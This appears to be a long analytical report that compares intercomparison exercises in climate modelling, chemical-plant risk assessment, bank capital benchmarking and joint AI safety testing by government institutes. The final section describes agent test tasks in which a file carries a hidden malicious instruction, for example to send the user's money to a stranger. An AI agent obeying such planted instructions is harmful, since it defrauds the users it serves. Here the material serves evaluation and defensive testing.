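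The third approach, called an emergent constraint, narrows a projection by measuring a present-day quantity that is related to a future change across the ensemble. In an invented example, models in which a certain cloud property has the value 1 project 2°C of warming, those with 2 project 4°C, and the rest fall on a straight line between them. If satellites measure 1.4, the line gives 2.8°C, and projections far from that become less credible.

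The method works best when physics explains why the two quantities are connected. Without such an explanation, the relationship may be due to chance, particularly if researchers have tried many quantities. This risk is greater when some of the models are related. If seven of the ten points on a line come from two model families, there are far fewer than ten independent points. Because the line is fitted to the models, any error they all share also carries over into the result.

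### The hot models

CMIP6 publicly tested these methods because so many of its models had a high climate sensitivity. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C. But in 2020, Sherwood and colleagues reviewed the evidence from recorded warming, climates of the distant past and individual physical processes, and concluded that the plausible range should be narrower than before.

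| Basis | Climate sensitivity | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP6, raw | 1.8–5.6°C | Lowest and highest of 27 models |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–4.1°C | 66% probability |
| IPCC sixth assessment, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | At least 66% probability |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the first covers every model and the other two allow for values outside them. The IPCC did not rule out a sensitivity of 5°C. But hot models made up a much larger share of the ensemble than the other evidence justified, which raised the average.

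The hot models had done well on the usual tests and were in many respects improvements on their predecessors. Parker explains that a model can score well overall but fail in the one respect that matters for a given question. Researchers therefore tested how the models' global temperature responded to rising greenhouse gases. One study compared simulated and observed warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were rising but other influences changed much less. Many of the hot models warmed too fast. Those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing its climate.

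In earlier assessments, the IPCC fitted a bell curve to the models' raw projections and used the central 90% as its range. It gave this range only a 66% chance of being right, to allow for the models' shared limitations. For global temperature in the sixth assessment, it instead averaged the ranges from three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by their agreement with observed warming. It then averaged the result with the range from a simple climate model whose settings matched the assessed climate sensitivity. Because this method drew on more evidence, the IPCC gave the final range at least a 90% chance of being right. For SSP5-8.5, a very high emission scenario, the range was 2.4 to 4.8°C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

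Depending on the scenario, the assessed warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, or 15 to 29% less warming when measured from 2015–2020. The two halves of the IPCC's calculation are not fully independent, since both use the record of recent warming. Both also depend on how one interprets the sea surface mismatch. If the cool Pacific and Southern Ocean reflect a natural swing that will reverse, recent warming understates future warming, and a test based on it will penalize the hot models too heavily. Evidence from the distant past does not depend on the warming since 1980, which is a good reason to use it as well.

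The IPCC published assessed figures only for a few global quantities, including temperature and sea level. A researcher studying heatwaves in Spain or harvests in India still had to use the raw archive, and many took a plain average of all the models. Hausfather and colleagues warned against this in a 2022 *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations*. They argued that the plain average had worked in earlier phases largely because the models' range happened to match other evidence, but that in CMIP6 it would exaggerate extreme heat, the loss of Arctic sea ice and other effects that grow with temperature.

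They offered two ways around the problem. A researcher can keep only models whose transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide doubles in the 1% run, lies between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This reproduces the IPCC's assessed temperatures closely but discards 40% of the models, including some that may be the best available for other purposes. A model's projection of drought in the American southwest, for example, has little to do with its climate sensitivity. Alternatively, a researcher can use every model but compare them at the same amount of global warming. Hot models reach 2°C earlier than cool ones, but both can show what rainfall looks like at that level of warming. The date at which the world will reach 2°C then has to be estimated separately.

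Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues disputed this advice in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). There is a good case for keeping the hot models when planning for bad outcomes, and Hausfather and colleagues themselves recommend them for studying unlikely but severe warming. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts screening as a stopgap but not as a lasting solution. Once researchers select models by their warming, the models no longer predict global temperature and only add regional detail to a figure obtained elsewhere. Screening also does not explain why the models ran hot.

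Intercomparison had made more progress on that question, by identifying low clouds outside the tropics as the source of much of the rise in sensitivity. But it could not establish which models had the right sensitivity. For that, researchers needed temperature records, evidence of past climates and studies of physical processes, which they could not get by adding more models to the ensemble.

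## How reference scenarios go out of date and are misread

All the groups in an intercomparison use the same scenarios, so comparing their results cannot show that a scenario is out of date. Researchers have to check the scenarios against energy prices, government policies and recorded emissions. The longest argument over whether a scenario is outdated has been about RCP8.5, the highest pathway in CMIP5, and SSP5-8.5, its successor in CMIP6.

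### From high-end case to "business as usual"

RCP8.5, published in 2011, describes a world with no climate policy and very high emissions. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather report in *Factcheck* (2026) that it was meant to sit at roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then in the literature. Baseline scenarios assume no effort to cut emissions, so RCP8.5 was high even for a world without climate policy. It did not look far-fetched at the time, because global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly half over the previous decade, and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

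The word "baseline" probably caused some of the later confusion. Modellers use it to mean the case against which they measure a policy's effect. Two of the other three RCPs levelled off at medium forcing and the lowest assumed drastic cuts, so authors who wanted a scenario without climate policy could choose only RCP8.5. Some papers called it "business as usual". Their readers could easily mistake the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 for the benefit of climate policy, when a typical baseline would have given a smaller gap. Detlef van Vuuren, who leads ScenarioMIP, told McSweeney and colleagues that the "business as usual" label was incorrect and that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome.

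In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi challenged the energy assumptions in RCP8.5. The scenario required global coal use to grow about five-fold by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting such a scenario as the likely future. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but then their growth flattened. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

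The CMIP6 scenarios were being completed when this criticism began, and SSP5-8.5 kept the same level of forcing. Researchers had no newer common set until 2026.

### The case for keeping it

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 by arguing that it still matched cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Cumulative emissions largely determine how much the planet warms, so the comparison is relevant, but a cumulative total is slow to reflect a change in trend. Suppose emissions start at 40 units a year and either stay there or rise by one unit every year. In the tenth year, the rising emissions are more than a fifth higher than the constant ones, but the ten-year totals differ by only 11%. After 75 years the totals are 3,000 and 5,775 units. A close match over the first decade or two is therefore weak evidence that a scenario will match emissions for the rest of the century.

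Other defences hold even if the emissions are unlikely. Warming can release more carbon dioxide and methane from the land and ocean, so lower human emissions might still lead to high forcing. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, so researchers cannot study them in a mild scenario. A strong forcing also makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variability. This last point is a good reason to run an extreme experiment, but the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide in the DECK serves much the same purpose, and people do not mistake it for a forecast.

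In Harvey's *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (2026), Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compares planning for the worst case to buying insurance. This is the best argument for having a scenario like RCP8.5, but it does not settle how extreme the scenario should be, since people do not insure against everything they can imagine.

### Retirement in CMIP7

Van Vuuren told Harvey that ScenarioMIP had not decided in advance to drop the 8.5 level. Its committee asked the teams that build emissions scenarios how high emissions could plausibly go, and some of the researchers involved expected a more extreme answer than they got. Van Vuuren and colleagues concluded that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

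By Hausfather's figures, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 in SSP5-8.5, compared with 55 billion in the new High scenario and about 40 billion today. He also ran High and the highest scenarios of the three previous generations through the same simple climate model. The earlier scenarios all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, compared with 3.3°C for High.

Jean-François Lamarque, a referee for the scenario paper, thought the draft still contained something close to RCP8.5 and asked whether its designers had ignored the criticism. He also asked why they could not reuse SSP5-8.5 with an updated starting point. Van Vuuren and colleagues replied in January 2026 that forcing in the High scenario would stay below 7 watts per square metre, and that too much had changed since CMIP6, including the cost of renewables and how fast countries were building them. They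 conceded that they had not answered one major criticism, that the scenarios still leave out climate damage to the economy.

Critics also objected that RCP8.5 assumed more coal use than anyone could expect to recover, and this objection applies to High, though less strongly. High assumes the use of considerably more fossil fuel than exists in reserves, meaning known deposits that companies could extract at current prices with current technology. Its designers respond that it stays well below estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today.

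Researchers close to the work give different explanations for the change. King, who co-wrote the scenario paper, credits climate action in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026). Hausfather attributes only part of the change to climate action. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do, and he estimates that real progress in reducing emissions accounts for about 0.7°C of that gap. He attributes the rest, more than half of the apparent improvement, to comparing current policies with a worst case that was never likely.

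The lowest CMIP6 scenario, SSP1-1.9, also went out of date, with much less controversy. Emissions in it begin to fall rapidly in 2020, but actual emissions did not. The new Very Low scenario allows 310 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in SSP1-1.9.

### The public reaction of 2026

American politicians had been attacking RCP8.5 for years. In 2018 the White House dismissed a climate report by 13 federal agencies partly because it used the scenario (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An executive order of May 2025 gave federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order said it was misleading to present the scenario as a likely outcome, and many climate scientists would agree.

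On 16 May 2026, about five weeks after the scenario paper appeared, President Trump wrote on social media that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The New York Post reported that the IPCC had quietly adjusted its scenarios, and Fox News described RCP8.5 as developed under the IPCC. McSweeney and colleagues corrected the president and the press, explaining that the scenarios come from CMIP, not the IPCC. Van Vuuren said that the IPCC's comments on the design had counted no more than any other reviewer's. The confusion is understandable, because the IPCC published its own scenarios until 2000 and CMIP still plans its work around IPCC reports.

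The scenario developers also objected to the word "wrong". "These scenarios are not prediction machines," van Vuuren told The New Republic. Gavin Schmidt, in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), pointed out that modelling groups have received new projections in every round of CMIP. Van Vuuren added that the news was bad overall, because the world is heading for 2.5 to 3°C of warming and can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C.

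These replies are right about forecasts. Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5?* goes further and argues that it makes no sense to call a scenario right or wrong. But ScenarioMIP requires its scenarios to be plausible, and ScenarioMIP's designers now say that SSP5-8.5 is not plausible, nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi made their case.

The dispute soon reached official publications. In August 2026 the US government proposed removing most results based on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a report that federal agencies use for planning, and allowed 15 days for comments. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler objected in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026). He found that 98 passages in the assessment mention either scenario. Ninety describe it as high or very high, the other eight do not describe it, and none calls it business as usual.

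Dessler also argued that the temperatures in SSP5-8.5 remain plausible even if its emissions do not. He ran SSP2-4.5, a medium scenario, through 841 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with the warming observed so far. In about four of them (0.5%), warming exceeded the middle result for SSP5-8.5. This supports keeping SSP5-8.5 only as an extreme case, and it does not support the upper half of that scenario's temperature range. Dessler accepts that researchers could study the same risk by running highly sensitive climate models on medium emissions, but few have done so. He also argues that most published research on severe warming uses the old scenarios, and that discarding that research would leave planners with little to replace it.

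### Plausible, with no probability attached

Van Vuuren and colleagues require every CMIP7 scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, but they do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Other researchers have published probabilities for future emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues say these depend on methods and subjective judgments that the scenario community does not widely share, and they leave the question to later research.

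Morris told Harvey that this reluctance has left users to judge for themselves how likely each scenario is, and that this is why people misunderstood RCP8.5 so easily. A user's decision can depend on that judgment. In an invented example, a town can spend $10 million on a sea wall that would prevent $100 million of damage if the world follows the High scenario, and none otherwise. The wall is worth its cost if the chance of the High scenario is above 10%. Two councils that have read the same climate projections will therefore make different decisions if one assumes a 20% chance and the other assumes 5%.

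The designers are right to be cautious about assigning probabilities, because emissions in 2080 depend on elections, wars and inventions that nobody can forecast, and a single official probability would look more certain than it was. But calling a scenario plausible already implies that its probability is above some threshold, and they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. They also expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, because they designed both to be as extreme as plausibility allows. They could publish a rough ranking, or the range of several experts' estimates, without claiming that the experts agree.

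CMIP7 removes one cause of the old confusion. It has no baseline without climate policy, and its designers say explicitly that High is not business as usual. Readers may next misunderstand Medium, in which present policies continue. The designers say that Medium, too, should not be considered the most likely scenario. But its estimated warming of 2.9°C lies within the range that van Vuuren himself gives for where the world is heading, and many readers will treat it as the forecast.

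### Years lost between scenario and simulation

Scenarios also go out of date while researchers are preparing and running them. When modelling groups finished the last CMIP6 scenario runs in 2020, about five years of the projected period had already passed. Impact researchers still had to correct biases in the climate models' output and add local detail, so the IPCC's report on impacts could make only limited use of the new runs.

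CMIP7 shortened the gap. Its scenarios start from 2023 records, so they reflect the pandemic and recent changes in gas use. The first climate runs took place in spring 2026, about a year and a half after the emissions teams began work. The scenarios also start to diverge in 2026.

The rest of the 2026 timetable held less well. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected the first scenario runs to take about three months, with more starting in June. CMIP had promised the input files for High and Very Low by January, but the last of them arrived about three months late, partly because researchers could not prepare the ozone and nitrogen files until other datasets were ready. Files for the other scenarios took longer, and one version of PCMDI's delivery list showed ozone files for only four of the seven scenarios. Hausfather wrote on 1 September that modelling groups were just starting the full simulations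 and that the first results should appear later in the year.

Impact researchers are again the last to get new projections. In June, the agricultural research organization CGIAR told users in *What's next* (2026) that nobody had yet produced detailed regional projections from CMIP7 for adaptation work in Africa. Even so, the CMIP7 scenarios are much more up to date than those of CMIP6 were at the same stage.

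One remedy would be to update the inputs more often, as Vaishali Naik and colleagues proposed in 2025. If researchers had been able to replace SSP5-8.5 in 2020, the argument over it might have ended sooner. But more versions of each scenario would then be in use, and more studies would have results that can't be compared directly.

### The review of the SSPs

The five descriptions of future society behind the scenarios are also under review. CMIP7 uses updated population and economic figures, but the descriptions are more than ten years old. Researchers will use the Scenario Evolution Process, which runs from 2026 to 2030, to decide whether they need a small update or a complete redesign. An international committee called ICONICS coordinates the process, according to the University of Denver's *Scenario Evolution Process*. The work began with a worldwide survey, and workshops will follow.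 Papers for a special issue of *Futures* are due by 3 January 2027.

The organizers are asking researchers whether scenarios should continue to explore what might happen or should also show how to reach a goal. They also ask whether a society should be able to switch pathways after a crisis, since each SSP now follows a single course to 2100, and whether the stories should include shocks such as pandemics and wars. They list known gaps as well: worlds without climate policy have become unrealistic, the SSPs handle inequality poorly, and they treat nature mainly as an input to the climate problem. The CMIP7 markers do little to address inequality, since none of them uses SSP4, the pathway about it.

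The process depends on volunteers, and its organizers are still seeking funding. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and others who designed the present scenarios sit on the ICONICS committee, so it has expertise, but they are reviewing their own work. A new framework in 2030 would come too late for the IPCC's next reports, which Utrecht University expects in 2028 or 2029.

Henrik Carlsen and colleagues argued in a 2024 commentary in *One Earth* that the SSPs neglect artificial intelligence. According to a summary by SEI, the Stockholm research institute whose staff co-wrote the commentary, AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and is developing so fast that it could soon make today's scenarios obsolete. Projected total economic output in 2100 is almost the same in the revised SSP2 as in the 2013 version, so the revised figures show no sign of a large effect from AI. The organizers' published list of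 gaps also omits AI, although researchers could raise it in response to the organizers' question about shocks.

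## Comparison exercises among safety analysts and banks

Most climate modelling groups are public bodies, and they can check their models against more than a century of observations. Safety analysts and banks have also compared their estimates on common inputs, but under harder conditions. Large ammonia tanks almost never burst, so an analyst has few accidents to learn from. A bank that rates its loans as safer needs less money from its shareholders, so it gains from a low estimate of risk.

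### Seven assessments of one ammonia plant

Around 1990 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, had several teams assess the risk from the same ammonia store. It wanted to compare their methods and data, and to find the size and sources of the uncertainties. Industry took part. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one team combined the nuclear safety department of the inspection company Vinçotte with safety staff from the chemical firm Solvay.

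Between 1998 and 2001 the JRC and Risø, a Danish national laboratory, ran a similar project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the plant used in the exercise, whose owner insisted on anonymity. It stored up to 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in one refrigerated tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised ones. The seven teams came from Britain's safety regulator, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, the University of Bologna and four research institutes. Because this was research, with an invented population around the plant, no permit depended on the answer. The project is therefore a good test of how analysts handle rare events, but it shows little about how they respond to commercial pressure.

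The project had five phases. The teams first studied the plant's documents and visited the site once, then listed what could go wrong, then calculated how likely the accidents were and how far the gas would spread. In the fourth phase they reworked selected cases to find out why their answers differed, and in the fifth the coordinators wrote up the results.

The differences were large enough to matter to a town planner. Five teams produced maps that could be compared, each showing the area where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying from an accident at the plant. The area's average radius was 125 metres on one map and 1,310 metres on another.

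### Misread facts and real disagreements

Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. After the first comparison, the coordinators set fixed values for some features of the plant, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams calculated again. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest.

| Accident | First round | With common plant facts |
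|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Bursting of a road tanker | 150 | 3,100 |

Two teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of about 8,000, mostly because they assumed different lengths of pipe and hours of use. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and the other assumed 900 metres in use all year. The extra length multiplies the estimate by 9, and the extra hours multiply it by 438. The second team also assumed two breaks a year per ten million metres of pipe, where the first assumed one, which doubles the estimate. Once both teams used the same length and hours, their estimates differed only by that factor of 2.

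The teams' estimates for the truck unloading arm reflected a real disagreement. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by mistake, a flange is defective, or someone connects the arm badly. Data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses accounted for most of its estimate. Without this team, the highest and lowest estimates would have differed by a factor of about 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the exercise could not show that it was wrong, and the team may have considered causes that the others' general failure statistics missed.

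The road tanker estimates moved further apart in the second round because one team raised its figure more than 600-fold. That team had already assumed ten deliveries a year, the number the coordinators then gave to everyone, so the new common input does not explain the increase.

The teams also interpreted the written scenarios differently. They had agreed to assess a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk, ahead of failure data and the choice of gas dispersion model.

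In other cases the science was unsettled. When refrigerated ammonia spills from a ship's tank onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. In a light wind, the estimated distance at which half an hour's exposure would kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Even so, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were more likely. All of them ranked a road tanker bursting among the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide, without estimating any probabilities, and ranked the same accident among the most likely.

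A single team's margin of error would have shown little of this disagreement between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the differences between teams.

The project did not test whether analysts' estimates converged in later work. The first JRC exercise was meant to build a common understanding of the state of the art, but about ten years later some first-round estimates still differed by a factor of 20,000. The teams were not all the same, so this is only weak evidence that the earlier exercise had little lasting effect.

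### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets. A risky loan counts for more in this total than a safe one. Large banks can get permission to calculate the weights with internal models, using estimates of how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

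By 2013 the average risk weight varied considerably between banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, wanted to know whether the banks held different assets or judged similar assets differently. Its report *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 banks and compared how 32 of them rated the same governments, banks and companies. Differences in what the banks owned explained most of the variation. Comparing ratings of the same borrowers isolated the variation that came from the banks' judgments. A cross-assessment, in which several teams each assess the same set of AI systems, could similarly separate differences between assessors from differences between systems.

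For some outlying banks, differences in practice could move the capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. Most banks fell within a narrower range. The ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, so a bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a ratio of 10%. If more optimistic estimates reduce the risk-weighted assets to 83, the ratio rises to 12%, even though the bank has not raised money or sold any loans.

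Like the chemical teams, the banks ranked risks very similarly but agreed much less on how large they were. Their ratings differed least for companies and most for governments. The Basel Committee says one reason may be that these borrowers rarely default, which leaves banks little data for estimating losses.

The Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that national supervisors and banks were already acting on what the study showed about each bank's relative position. The Committee also ran two comparisons of trading portfolios that year. Fifteen banks took part in the first, which the Basel Committee (2013) published in January, and the second covered more complex positions. According to vLex's *Basel Committee On Banking Standards Second Report On Risk-Weighted Assets*, a later study of loans to households and small businesses tested whether banks' estimates bore a reasonable relation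 to outcomes, a test that is easier for loans that default fairly often.

By 2016 the Committee was proposing to restrict internal models and set a floor under the capital requirements they produced. IIF (2016), an international banking association, replied that capital rules should stay sensitive to risk, partly because banks also use the resulting capital figures to price deals and set staff pay. Although it came from an industry that stood to need more capital, the argument has merit, since a rule that treats all borrowers alike gives a bank no reason to prefer safe ones.

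### A yearly exercise required by law

European Union law requires banks to take part in an annual comparison if they use internal models to set their capital. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, runs it. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries. Each bank received the same 105 imaginary holdings, such as shares, bonds and currency contracts, combined into 168 portfolios.

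The exercise has a safeguard that ASSURANCE lacked in its first round. Before calculating any risk, each bank reports what every holding is worth at 5.30 p.m. on a set day. A value far from those of other banks suggests the bank has misread the description, and its supervisor can ask for a correction. In 2024 the reported values of currency holdings had a dispersion of 19%. The EBA clarified how to record one type of contract, and the dispersion fell to 3%.

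The EBA measures dispersion by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles:

dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

If a quarter of the banks report a risk below 86 and a quarter report one above 114, the dispersion is (114 − 86)/(114 + 86), or 14%. The table gives the dispersion for three measures of risk. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Stressed value at risk repeats the calculation for a period of market turmoil. The incremental risk charge covers defaults and downgrades of the companies and governments that issued the bonds in the portfolio.

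| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 18% | 27% | 21% | 14% |
| Stressed value at risk | 29% | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Incremental risk charge | 49% | 43% | 45% | 43% |

The spread in banks' estimates of ordinary value at risk has halved since 2021, but starting from 2021 exaggerates the improvement, because the pandemic had unsettled markets and widened the differences. Simpler portfolios and clearer instructions have also reduced the spread over the years, so not all of the improvement comes from banks' judgments converging. The spread in stressed value at risk fell to 21% in 2023 and 2024 and then rose again. Banks choose which period of market turmoil to use for this measure, and those that chose 2008–2009 agreed with each other more closely. The spread in the measure that depends on rare defaults has hardly changed since 2021.

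To test how much the calculation method mattered, EBA staff calculated value at risk from each bank's simulated daily profits and losses in one standard way. The spread between banks' results usually shrank but did not disappear. The remaining differences must have arisen before this step, for example because some banks' models leave out certain risks.

The record for loans is longer. EBA (2026), a report on credit risk, follows a fixed group of banks from 2015 to 2025. The range containing nearly all of their average default estimates for companies narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Estimates from the middle half of the banks hardly changed, so the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. Estimates of how much a bank loses after a default show no clear trend, partly because collateral and insolvency law differ between countries.

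Regulators did much more than publish comparisons in that decade. In 2016 the EBA set out a programme of common definitions and estimation rules, and the European Central Bank carried out a large review of internal models. The EBA thinks this work may explain the narrower range, and nobody can say how much the yearly comparison contributed by itself. Banks were due to finish most of the programme's changes by January 2022, but some will finish only during 2026.

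Banks' estimates could fall within a narrow range and still all be too optimistic, so the EBA also compares them with actual defaults. On average, the estimates were above the default rates of the previous ten years for every class of loan. This is only partly reassuring, because those years included no downturn like that of 2008. Banks with more defaults tended to give higher estimates, but the estimates of banks with similar default records still differed widely, and the EBA has not yet established why.

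Supervisors must investigate a bank whose results differ greatly from its peers', and must act if the bank underestimates its capital needs for reasons unrelated to its actual risk. In the 2025 exercise, they judged almost half of the loan estimates adequate. In several classes of loan, they judged 10 to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, while the share judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. One would expect this pattern because banks gain from low estimates, although supervisors also have more reason to look for low estimates than high ones. When supervisors were asked how they had used the results, the most common answer (49%) was that they had not used them to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem.

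The ASSURANCE teams took part under a research contract that paid for a single project. Because banks are legally required to take part, their exercises have continued long enough to show trends. However, in its June 2026 report on the 2025 exercise, the EBA complained that some banks were disregarding its instructions for a newer set of test portfolios.

The EBA dropped its 2026 market-risk exercise for internal models because new rules are coming and it expects most banks that use these models to move to a standard method set by regulators. Dispersion averages only 8% with the main part of the standard method, according to the press release from EBA (2026). This is to be expected, since the banks apply the same formula.

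## Tests and risk assessments run across several AI developers

The ASSURANCE teams all studied the same ammonia plant, and the banks in the Basel study all rated the same borrowers, so the differences in their answers came from the assessors. Several assessors can likewise examine one AI system, or one assessor can examine several developers' systems, in which case the differences come mainly from the systems. Since 2024, government institutes, two AI developers and a nonprofit have tried versions of both approaches.

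### Three institutes test one AI system

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an AI system that Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results just before its first meeting. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test in which some questions have no answer. Both were probably too easy for AI systems by then, but this mattered little because the institutes wanted to learn how to test together rather than find out more about Llama. Their staff met every week and used two testing programs, Inspect and Moonshot.

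| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

For the maths test, all three institutes showed the system eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the system initially got 3.6% of the problems wrong in the American results and 10.1% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code, read through the system's answers together, and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Once Singapore had corrected for this, its score was almost the same as the American one.

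The teams' reading comprehension scores differed because of deliberate choices. The British and Singaporean teams gave the system basic instructions. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. These two teams reported margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which did not account for differences in instructions between teams. A reader who saw only one score would therefore have thought it much more certain than it was. The same problem had occurred in the European reliability exercise.

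The pilot resembled a climate intercomparison in form, since the questions and the AI system stayed the same while the testers varied. The teams could therefore trace a difference in results to a few lines of code. But they were measuring a test score. Estimating the probability of a harm requires many more choices, and the pilot does not show how much three institutes would differ over those.

### Agents in nine languages

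The network ran a second exercise in February 2025 and a third in July. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Staff came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using much the same method as in February. The UK's AI Security Institute led the work on cybersecurity.

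The tests for fraud and leaks consisted of 158 tasks, 79 for each risk, from seven public datasets and a new one that Kenya contributed. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting several messages from a file when one of them contained a password.

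The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two AI systems attempted the tasks, a larger closed one and a smaller one that anyone can download. The report names neither. The organizers wrote simulated tools by hand for the agents to use, because tools simulated by an AI system would have responded differently from one run to the next.

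Two more AI systems graded the agents' behaviour, where the February exercise had used one, and then people graded it as well. Seah and colleagues used two main measures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passed / all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks where a person and an AI judge disagreed / tasks that a person could assess

For example, if people passed 90 of the 158 tasks, the pass rate would be 57%. If they could assess 150 of the tasks and an AI judge disagreed with them on 30, the discrepancy rate would be 20%.

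A higher pass rate does not always mean a safer agent. An agent that refuses a task passes if the task is malicious but fails if it is harmless. On the tasks that needed careful handling, an agent also fails if it cannot use the tools. The smaller system could therefore score lower than the larger one without doing more harm.

The discrepancy rate probably makes the AI judges look somewhat more accurate than they were. It counts only disagreements over pass or fail, so if a person thought the agent had partly carried out a fraud and the judge thought it had completed one, the two count as agreeing. The people grading could also see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

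Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so the testing software could not cause differences of the kind seen in the pilot. But the graders changed with the language, so if an agent passed fewer tasks in Kiswahili than in French, the cause could be the agent, the translation or stricter graders. To learn more about how method affected the results, France and South Korea ran variations, and the cybersecurity report includes separate analyses of changed prompts and of bugs in the test machines. Seah and colleagues say that the scores were not the main point, because agent testing was still so new.

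### What the network has standardized

The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to write down what they are measuring, and why, before they start, and to check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers. If they revise their prompts or scoring rules, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

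Under the guidance, scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every AI system. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the question. An evaluator should keep the prompt fixed to learn how well it works on several systems, but may have to write a different prompt for each system to learn the most that system can do, because a prompt that suits one system can hide the abilities of another.

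CMIP leaves tuning to the modelling groups for a similar reason, and this freedom has a similar drawback. In the 2024 pilot, a single AI system's scores differed by 5 to 9 points under different instructions. If evaluators wrote separate prompts for two developers' systems and the systems scored 5 points apart, part of the gap might exist only because one set of prompts was better. Good records help readers judge this, but they do not remove the problem.

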